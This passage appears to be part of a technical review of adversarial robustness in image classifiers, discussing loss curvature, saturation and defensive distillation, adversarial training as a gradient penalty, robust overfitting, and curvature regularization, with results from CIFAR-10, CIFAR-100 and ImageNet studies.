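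Let zⱼ be the score of class j, pⱼ its probability, and yⱼ = 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The input gradient is

∇L = Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∇zⱼ

Both the probabilities and the score gradients can change along the path, so the Hessian is a sum of two parts, a split that Srinivas and colleagues use to explain some of their results:

H = Σⱼ pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ḡ)(∇zⱼ − ḡ)ᵀ + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∇²zⱼ

Here ḡ is the probability-weighted average of the score gradients. The first sum is the softmax part. Along any direction, it equals the variance of the rates at which the class scores change, so it is never negative. The second sum is the network part, which is zero wherever the scores are locally linear in the input.

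In a ReLU network the scores are piecewise linear, so the part of the loss's Hessian that comes from the network's own curvature is zero at almost every image. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derived the exact Hessian for this case. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) had already proved that this Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The slope of the loss along a straight path therefore cannot fall while the path stays within one linear piece. Where two pieces meet, the gradient jumps, and the slope may rise or fall. *TASTE* (2026) also relies on piecewise linearity, which lets it calculate second derivatives of class probabilities from first derivatives alone.

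Singla and colleagues also show that if there are many classes and the predicted one has a probability close to 1, the softmax part of the Hessian has approximately one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is nearly parallel to the input gradient. The loss then curves mainly along its steepest direction, as it does with two classes. In their tests of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, adding the Hessian hardly changed which pixels appeared important when the network was confident, but could change them considerably when it was not.

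With a third class, normalized curvature (L″/L′) can rise even when the scores change linearly. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 3 − t and another by 13 − 20t, so the second rival starts far behind but catches up quickly. L″/L′ is then 1.0 at the start of the path, 18 halfway and 0.02 at the end. The spike on ImageNet could therefore come from a faster-rising rival class overtaking, from nonlinear scores, or from both.

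Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured only the total curvature, not the two parts separately. They estimated it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian to find the largest eigenvalue. To save computation, they used two iterations and started from the gradient. If the result of Singla and colleagues carries over to Swin-B, that starting point works well for measuring the softmax part on images the model classifies confidently, but may miss strong curvature in other directions.

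There is better evidence on CIFAR-100 that the network part can be large. Srinivas and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-18, all with about 77% accuracy. They replaced the ReLUs with smooth activation functions so that second derivatives exist everywhere. Their low-curvature network limits how sharply the activation functions bend and how much the layers amplify their inputs, but does not penalize the loss gradient:

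| Training | Gradient norm (L2) | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 |
| Gradient norm penalty | 8.9 | 777 |

The low-curvature network has slightly larger gradients than the standard one but less than a fifth of its Hessian norm. If the softmax part had made up most of the standard network's Hessian, we would expect a much smaller drop, unless the networks' confidence also differed greatly. The gradient penalty also lowers the Hessian norm, although it does not target it. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the softmax part contains products of two score gradients. Halving every score gradient would reduce that part to a quarter. But the Hessian norm fell to about an eighth while the gradient norm fell by slightly more than half, so the penalty probably reduced the network part too.

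### Small gradients at confident images

The gradient formula has a common factor:

∇L = (1 − p_y) × (average gradient of the wrong classes' scores − ∇z_y)

The average weights each wrong class by its share of the remaining probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient vanishes as p_y approaches 1, and that a network can reach this state, called saturation, just by multiplying its scores by a constant. The Hessian vanishes with the gradient, so the second derivative is also a poor predictor of how much the loss will rise. With two classes, m₀ = 10 and k = 30, the loss rises from 0.00005 to 20, but the tangent approximation predicts a final loss of 0.0014 and the quadratic approximation predicts 0.02.

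This probably explains why the 25 images that withstood PGD-10 on the natural ResNet-50 had an average L1 gradient norm of only 0.030 in measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, even though AutoAttack broke them all.

Suppose the margin gradient of these 25 images has an L1 norm of 3,000. This is cautious, since the other images' loss gradients average 3,021 and already include the factor 1 − p_y. For the loss gradient to be 0.030, 1 − p_y must then be about 0.00001, which corresponds to a margin of 11.5. In the linear approximation, a perturbation of 4/255 can lower the margin by 47, four times the amount needed to change the label.

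Small gradients alone do not stop PGD, so it is less clear why PGD-10 failed on them. Rounding may be part of the reason. In the usual 32-bit format, computers store a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 as exactly 1. This happens at margins above 17, and the true class then contributes nothing to the gradient. An average of 0.030 could include several such images. AutoAttack also takes more steps and uses other objectives, either of which could explain some of its success.

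In the natural Swin-B, the images that withstood PGD-10 differ much less from the rest. One possible reason is label smoothing, which is common in Swin training and discourages extreme confidence.

Saturation is easiest to see on training images, which networks often fit almost perfectly. Yao and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy. Its average gradient norm was 0.05 on the training images and 20.41 on the test images. Yet FGSM with ε = 0.02 reduced its training accuracy to 48.07%. If the 0.05 is an L2 norm, the L1 norm can be at most 2.8, and the linear estimate of the average rise in loss is at most 0.06. The actual rise must have been several times larger, because more than half of the images were misclassified, each with a loss of at least 0.69.

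Normalized curvature helps to explain the gap between training and test images, which the gradient norm alone could not. With two classes, the factor σ(−m) appears in the gradient and in both parts of the Hessian, so it cancels:

C = ‖σ(m) ∇m∇mᵀ − ∇²m‖ / ‖∇m‖₂

When the network classifies an image correctly and confidently, σ(m) is almost 1, and C depends only on how the margin changes around the image. Srinivas and colleagues found that under standard training, gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the average normalized curvature differed by only 2.5%. They leave the reason open. The formula suggests that the scores are about as steep around training images as around test images, and that the loss gradients differ mainly because the network is more confident on training images.

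### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence that turned out to work largely through saturation. They trained a network with its scores divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. They then used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design, again at temperature T. For use after training, they set the second network's temperature back to 1.

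Papernot and colleagues' attack changed a few pixels by a large amount to make the network choose a particular wrong class. With training at temperature T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that training at a high temperature had made the network less sensitive to its input, and expected the effect to persist at T = 1.

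*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives a simpler explanation. A network can compensate for the division by 100 during training by producing scores about 100 times larger. The sum of the absolute scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. When the division stops after training, a margin that would have been 3 becomes about 300, and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. The 32-bit format cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero.

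Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradients, and made two smaller changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels for the same attack on an ordinary network. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image with or without distillation. On MNIST, the temperature was almost uncorrelated with the distance to the adversarial examples (−0.05).

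They conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance to the easiest wrong class rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Saturation also doesn't explain everything they saw. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the scores by T, and they could not say why.

An attack can also avoid saturation by lowering the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the true one. With two classes, the loss for the wrong label is ln(1 + eᵐ). It falls along the path at the rate k σ(m), which is close to k when the classifier is confident in the true label. The software must compute this loss directly from the scores, because a probability rounded to zero has no usable logarithm. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler and older attacks than Carlini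 and Wagner's can also defeat defensive distillation.

AutoAttack includes attacks that do not depend on the scale of the scores. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes one that uses the gradients of score differences, so multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change its result. Croce and Hein added a version of PGD whose objective divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the scale cancels. On the networks they tested under L∞ attacks, the best ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with this objective.

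The networks behind the average differ widely. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined 19 defended models and found irregular scores or input gradients in four. PGD on the cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by more than 7% for those four and was considerably more accurate for the other 15.

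## Why does the loss still rise in adversarially trained models?

PGD selects the image at the end of an attack path for its high loss, so we should expect the loss to rise somewhat in any classifier whose output varies within the budget, however well it was trained. A classifier that gave every image the same scores would show no rise, but it would be useless.

The size of the rise is what needs explaining, because in principle it could be very small. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm. Imagine a two-class network whose margin falls steadily from M at one of these images to −M at the other. The margin is zero halfway, at a distance of R = 0.106, and an attack with budget ε lowers it to

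M(1 − ε/R)

At ε = 8/255, the attack removes 30% of the margin. If M = 5, the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.029, and both losses are smaller for larger M. Real networks have much higher losses under attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54.2% of test images under PGD at the same ε. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss under attack was at least 0.38.

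### What adversarial training minimizes

The highest loss within the budget is the sum of the clean loss and the rise:

max L(x + δ) = L(x) + [ max L(x + δ) − L(x) ]

Adversarial training minimizes the attacked loss, which is the sum of the clean loss and the rise under attack, regardless of how much each contributes. For example, a network with a clean loss of 0.5 and an attacked loss of 1.1 has a rise of 0.6. It does better on this objective than a network with a clean loss of 0.9 and an attacked loss of 1.2, even though the second network's rise is only 0.3.

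Training can also remove the rise altogether by producing a model that ignores its input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that for a linear classifier, setting every weight to zero minimizes the attacked loss once the attack budget is large enough. For example, if a single feature equals μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the classifier multiplies it by a positive weight w, an attack that shifts the feature by ε leaves a score of w(μ − ε) in favour of the right class. When ε is larger than μ, any positive weight gives a higher attacked loss than a weight of zero. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, large budgets made it harder for training to move away from the initial weights, and some runs ended with a constant classifier. Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial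 training produced constant classifiers in small networks that could have learned the task with natural training.

If ε is smaller than μ, giving the feature a larger weight w lowers the loss under attack, but the attack still reduces the score by wε. A robust classifier that works at all relies on features like this. It has dropped the features that an attack can reverse, and its loss rises because the attack still weakens the ones it kept.

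Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show this with a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Natural training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 gave weight only to strongly correlated pixels, and the L1 norm of the weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. In a linear classifier an attack can lower the score by ε times this norm, so the largest possible drop shrank from 8.2 to 2.7. (The same table lists a higher accuracy on attacked test images than on clean ones, which is impossible, so at least one of its figures is wrong.)

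The TRADES method adds a separate loss term, with weight β, that penalizes the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. Yang and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, measuring how much the outputs can change per unit of L∞ distance within the budget. The value was 426 for natural training, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with β = 6. TRADES was also slightly more accurate than adversarial training on clean images (84.46% against 83.51%) and more accurate under attack (48.58% against 43.51%). Part of the rise that remains after adversarial training therefore comes from the choice of objective.

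### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

For small budgets, adversarial training approximately minimizes the clean loss plus ε‖∇L‖₁, the linear estimate behind gradient norm regularization. Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues covers the common variant that gives clean and attacked images equal weight:

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + δ) ≈ ½ L(x) + ½ [ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖ ] = L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇L(x)‖

As before, the norm is the dual of the one that limits the attack.

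In tests on CIFAR-10 at many training strengths, networks trained with gradient penalties had nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and clean accuracy as networks trained on attacked images at the corresponding strength. Training on seven-step PGD images gave similar curves, although the derivation of this match assumes a single linear step.

The half-and-half variant has half the penalty, so it should give higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. Training only on attacked images gave 79.57% accuracy on clean images and 41.93% under attack, while the half-and-half mix gave 84.72% and 37.56%. This agreement is only qualitative because 8/255 is not a small budget.

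A penalty of this kind shrinks the gradient until any further reduction would raise the clean loss by more than it lowers the penalty. At ε = 4/255, lowering the L1 norm by 10 lowers the penalty by 0.16, so it reduces the total loss only if the clean loss rises by less than that. The norm therefore need not reach zero. The penalty also applies to the slope at the clean image, and the slope can increase farther along the path, partly because of the shape of the cross-entropy.

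### A theorem for two-layer networks

The derivation above compares two objectives for fixed weights. It doesn't show what kind of classifier training ends up with. That is the subject of the theorem by Lunk and colleagues mentioned earlier. Its objective has three terms: the average loss on clean images, a weight decay term with coefficient λ, and the average amount by which a perturbation within the budget can push the network's output f towards the wrong label. Their assumptions are as follows:

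- The network has two layers with ReLUs, there are two classes, and the inputs lie in a bounded region.
- The loss grows at most in proportion to the output, and constant classifiers do clearly worse than the best one. The cross-entropy meets this condition if both classes occur.
- Each class has a continuous probability density, and together the two densities are positive everywhere in the region.
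- Some function in the class that very wide two-layer networks can represent reaches the lowest possible expected loss.
- As the number of training examples n and the width m grow, ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate, but slowly enough that (ln n)^1.5/(ε√n) + 1/(ε√m) also goes to zero.

Under these conditions, the trained networks have a subsequence that converges to a solution of

minimize: average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity of f

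among all classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss. The constant α is the limit of λ/ε.

In this limit, accuracy takes priority, so if the best classifiers have to tell two classes apart, f must change somewhere between them. Lunk and colleagues point out that the minimization favours a gradient of exactly zero at many images and a nonzero gradient at images near the decision boundary. An attack path leads towards the boundary, so it would leave a flat region and enter a steeper one. This fits the growing gradient norms that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured in robust networks, although the cross-entropy alone can also produce growth.

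With the cross-entropy loss, the theorem's objective is similar to that of ordinary adversarial training, but not identical. The researchers expect the original adversarial training objective to lead to a penalty on the gradient of the loss rather than the gradient of the output, but they have not proved this. The two objectives gave very similar results in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

The density condition also fits photographs poorly, because it rules out empty space between the classes. Real datasets are also far from the theorem's limit. For example, the rates m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) satisfy the theorem. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, they give a realistic budget of about 7/255, but the sum that must approach zero is still about 6.

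### Is the remaining slope the price of accuracy?

If accuracy requires features that an attack can reverse, training that balances clean loss against gradient norm will leave the loss with a steep slope. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where this is provable. The label y is +1 or −1. The first feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is about 3/√d. Each of these weak features alone is almost useless for predicting y, but the sign of their average matches y more than 99% of the time.

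An attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature of a +1 example so that they look exactly like those of a −1 example, but the first feature is too large to change. An input whose first feature is +1 and whose weak features look like −1 can therefore arise in two ways. On clean data, it is a −1 example with a misleading first feature, so an accurate classifier must answer −1. Under attack, it is usually a +1 example with shifted weak features, so the same answer is wrong. The second case is 19 times as common as the first (0.95/0.05), so a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. This limits robust accuracy to 19% at 99% clean accuracy, and to 76% at 96%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution itself.

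They also measured the cost on CIFAR-10, with each network attacked at its own training budget (accuracies in percent):

| Budget | Clean images, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training | Under attack, natural training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 0.99 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 0.08 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 0.00 |

Natural training gave 92.20% accuracy on clean images. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most noticeably on MNIST, but with larger training sets it lowered it.

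Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in real datasets do not overlap in the way this example requires. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
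| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures. All the distances are more than twice the budget, so the boxes of allowed perturbations around images of different classes don't overlap. If the same holds for every image that could occur, with classes at least 2r apart, then a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no perturbation up to size r can fool. The proof constructs a classifier that computes the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. Its outputs change slowly because changing the input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount.

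I don't think this settles the argument. A sample from the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that distribution. With 3,072 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by roughly 3.8 in at least one feature, about 35 times the perturbation budget of 0.11 at which the theorem applies. Random examples in so many dimensions are nearly always far apart, so large distances within a dataset are weak evidence about the underlying distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of actual images guarantee nothing about the full distribution. They do show that the usual datasets contain no images of different classes so close together that a network must be fragile. But the classifier in their proof requires knowing every possible image of each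 class, while a network has to learn from examples.

In practice, robust networks still have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

### Robust on the training images only

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, and their measurements partly support this. Under PGD-10, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of training images but only 43.51% of test images. The network could evidently represent a function that stays nearly flat around its 50,000 training images, but the function was much less flat around new images.

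Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the gap for TRADES (β = 6) from 42.65 to 26.49 percentage points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. For adversarial training, it reduced the gap by about six points but did not improve robust test accuracy.

The gap between training and test images tends to grow late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines. *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (Li and Spratling, 2022) measured the rise in loss (attacked loss minus clean loss) over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The gap in this rise between test and training images widened throughout, under both natural and adversarial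 training. After the first cut in the learning rate, the gradient norms on the two sets of images also diverged.

They propose two causes. The first is the clean loss, which is part of the adversarial objective. To test this, they trained networks on single-step attacks with a share α of the clean loss removed:

L(x + δ) − αL(x)

The gap in attacked loss between test and training images shrank as α increased. This only partly supports their explanation, because some of the narrowing may reflect a poorer fit to the training images. At α = 1, the objective is the rise in loss itself, which would be zero for a constant classifier.

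The second cause is that the attacks used in training become weaker. Li and Spratling measured this by dividing the rise in loss from the training attack by the rise from a 50-step PGD attack on the same network. This ratio fell during training as the loss surface became more curved, because an attack with few steps follows a curved surface less well. Weaker attacks amount to a weaker gradient penalty, which lets the surface curve further. Li and Spratling checked this by weakening strong attacks, either by shrinking them or by reversing the sign of some pixel changes, and training a robust network on them for one epoch. The weaker the attacks were, the more curved the loss surface became.

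Remedies for robust overfitting show how much of the slope is avoidable. One remedy, by Li and Spratling, penalizes the largest differences between the class scores of clean and attacked images. Another, from earlier work, also trains the network to imitate two teachers, one trained naturally and one adversarially. The table combines both with weight averaging, which uses the mean of the weights from many points in training. All the networks are a version of ResNet-18, the budget is 8/255, and the gradient norms are averages over test images:

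| Training | Clean accuracy, end (%) | AutoAttack, best epoch (%) | AutoAttack, end (%) | L1 gradient norm, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.88 | 2.61 | 0.00 | 276.0 |
| PGD-10 | 83.58 | 46.50 | 40.42 | 30.9 |
| PGD-10, score penalty, averaging | 82.09 | 50.55 | 49.73 | 13.9 |
| PGD-10, two teachers, averaging | 84.73 | 49.58 | 49.26 | 16.8 |

In the last row, with the same architecture and photographs, the gradient norm is 46% lower than after plain PGD training, and clean accuracy is about one point higher. So at least that much of the slope was not needed for accuracy. Natural training is still ten points more accurate on clean images, and neither remedy closes that gap.

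Overfitting probably explains less of the rise in the ImageNet networks. Yang and colleagues found a gap of 8.23 points between attacked training and test images on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 49.94 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because Restricted ImageNet has fewer classes than CIFAR-10 and its attack budget was 0.005, about a third of 4/255.

### More data and larger networks

A network that is robust on its training images but not on new ones may need more training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches this conclusion for networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the distance the input moves. These networks have a guaranteed minimum robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether an attack was strong enough. For them, too, the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize.

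The size of the network also matters, because a robust boundary often has to be more complicated than a merely accurate one. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a small MNIST network and compared a CIFAR-10 network with one ten times as wide. In both cases, larger networks had a lower loss under attack after adversarial training. But a lack of capacity can hardly be the main obstacle for a network that withstands attacks on 93% of its training images, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

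*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws on CIFAR-10, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount and quality of training data, and the amount of computation. Better synthetic training images, a better balance between network and dataset size, and more computation all improved robust accuracy. The best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. Seven years earlier, the network of Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% under PGD-20, a weaker test. The 2024 figure may no longer be the record.

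The robust networks in *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, have ImageNet accuracies of 26% to 64% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 50% to 84% on clean images. Of these 30 networks, 29 used no additional training data. Even the network with 64% accuracy misclassifies more than a third of the attacked images. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss under attack is at least about 0.25. The adversarially trained Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has 56.12% accuracy under attack, eight points below the best network.

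### Attacked images that people misclassify

The scaling laws also suggest that accuracy on attacked images has a ceiling below 100%, however much computation is used. To find out why, the scaling study showed people the attacked images that its best network got wrong, and they misclassified many of them too. In these cases the perturbation had changed what the picture shows, or at least made it unclear, even though the change to every pixel stayed within the budget.

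When an attack makes an image look more like another class, the original label is no longer a fair standard. If a blurred cat now looks more like a dog, a good classifier should give "cat" a lower probability, so the loss should rise. A network whose loss stayed low would be insensitive to a change that people can see.

A picture can become ambiguous without coming close to any particular photograph of another class, especially at 32 by 32 pixels, where a few changed values can blur an ear or a beak. This is consistent with the large distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, because those are distances between pairs of existing photographs.

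Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD attacks with budgets far above those used in training. On a naturally trained network, the attacks added what looked like noise, but on a robust network, they often made images look like members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues then blended each original image with its attacked version, which amounts to following a very long attack path, and saw one class turn smoothly into another. Because the apparent class changes along such a path, any sensible classifier's loss for the original label has to rise somewhere on it.

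On ImageNet, however, they used a budget of 0.25 to get this effect, 16 times the 4/255 at which the Swin-B paths end. Changes of 4/255 are hard to see in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so ambiguous images probably explain less of the rise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the images are small and the budget is twice as large, at 8/255.

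## What does the curvature at the clean image predict?

In a robust network, extrapolating from the slope at the clean image underestimates the rise in loss, because the slope grows along the attack path. The second derivatives at the clean image, which form the Hessian, give the initial rate of that growth. If the loss were exactly quadratic within the perturbation budget, the slope and Hessian at the clean image would determine how much the loss changes anywhere within the budget, and therefore the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

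### The nearest adversarial example under a quadratic loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived bounds on this distance for two classes. With two classes, an attack succeeds once it raises the loss to ln 2, or 0.69. Let c be the rise the attack needs, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H (which they assume is not negative), and u the matching eigenvector, with length 1. All norms are L2 norms. Let r* be the shortest perturbation r for which

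g·r + ½ rᵀHr ≥ c

Their Theorem 1 then gives

(‖g‖/ν) [ √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ] ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) [ √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 ]

Both bounds come from solving a quadratic equation. A perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a through the slope, when it points along g, and by at most ½νa² through the curvature, when it points along u. The total increase is therefore at most ‖g‖a + ½νa², and the smallest a for which this sum reaches c is the lower bound. The upper bound comes from moving the image along u, in whichever direction the loss rises. This increases the loss by exactly |g·u|a + ½νa², which reaches c when a equals the right-hand side. Since this perturbation succeeds, the shortest successful one cannot be longer.

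For a numerical example, take ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and |g·u| = 0.5:

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The slope and the clean loss are the same in every row, yet the nearest adversarial example moves much closer as the curvature increases.

The size of this effect depends on distance. If ν is also the spectral norm of H, then ν/‖g‖ is the normalized curvature C. Write d = c/‖g‖ for the distance that the slope alone predicts. The lower bound becomes

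(1/C) [ √(1 + 2Cd) − 1 ]

At Cd = 4, this is half of d. At Cd = 0.01, it is within 1% of d, so the curvature hardly matters for an image that close to the boundary.

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along the top eigenvector. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine similarity between the gradient and this eigenvector was 0.43 for a naturally trained network and 0.90 after further training on attacked images. Two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.02. In the example with ν = 1, a similarity of 0.43 puts the upper bound 43% above the lower one, and 0.90 reduces the gap to 6%.

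These results hold for the quadratic approximation but not necessarily for the network. In the earlier two-class example with a starting margin of 3, the formula overestimates the distance to the boundary by 46%, while using the slope alone gives more than four times the true distance. The lower bound therefore does not guarantee that a real network is safe within that distance.

### Eigenvalues before and after adversarial training

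Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned naturally trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They chose this over adversarial training from scratch to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They generated the examples with DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary.

They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images. In the naturally trained networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones on both datasets. In cross-sections through the images, the decision boundaries also became flatter and moved further away.

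Fine-tuning probably shrank the gradients too, so normalized curvature allows a fairer comparison. Srinivas and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-100 and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | Training | Gradient norm (L2) | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Natural | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 |
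| Swin-B, ImageNet | Natural | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

On CIFAR-100, adversarial training reduces the Hessian norm twelvefold but the normalized curvature only about fourfold, so smaller gradients account for a good part of the change. The training was mild, with three attack steps and an L2 budget of 0.1. The drop on ImageNet is far larger, but the averages for the natural network are very uncertain, with standard deviations about ten times the means. On both datasets, adversarial training made the loss closer to linear as well as less steep.

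A straighter loss should make simple attacks nearly as effective as elaborate ones, because the gradient at the clean image stays accurate for longer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 (accuracies in percent):

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 38.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 61.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

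Using twenty attack steps instead of one lowers the natural network's accuracy by 37.8 points and the fine-tuned network's by 4.1 points. The approximation seems to get worse at larger budgets, since the difference was about ten points for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255.

Adversarial training may align the gradient more closely with the top eigenvector by removing most of the curvature in the class scores. The softmax part would then make up more of the remaining Hessian, and its curvature lies mainly along the gradient, at least when the network is confident.

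### Training for low curvature

Robust networks could have low curvature as a side effect. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any attacked images, then checked whether the networks were robust. They call the method CURE, for curvature regularization.

CURE starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries. Two gradients are enough to estimate Hz:

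Hz ≈ [ ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ] / h

Averaging over many random directions would be slow, and most directions have little curvature anyway. They therefore used a single direction in which they expected high curvature, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. The training objective is

L(x) + γ ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², with z = sign(∇L(x)) / ‖sign(∇L(x))‖

They fine-tuned naturally trained networks on this objective for 20 epochs. The weight γ was 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet, and h grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs.

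The value of h determines whether CURE penalizes curvature at the clean image. Since z has length 1, a step of h = 1.5 changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.027. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the pixel range as 0 to 255, and on that scale the change is tiny compared with a budget of 8. If the step instead applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, as is common in training code, the change equals 6.9 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly the whole budget. This second reading fits better with their aim of measuring how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood. If it is right, CURE compares the clean image with a point close to the edge of the budget, and its success is evidence more about the neighbourhood than about the clean image alone.

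The results on CIFAR-10, under PGD-20 at 8/255, were as follows (in percent):

| Network | Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Natural | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Natural | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |

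On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-10 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE scored lower because adversarial training also controls higher-order effects, or because they had not found the best h and γ.

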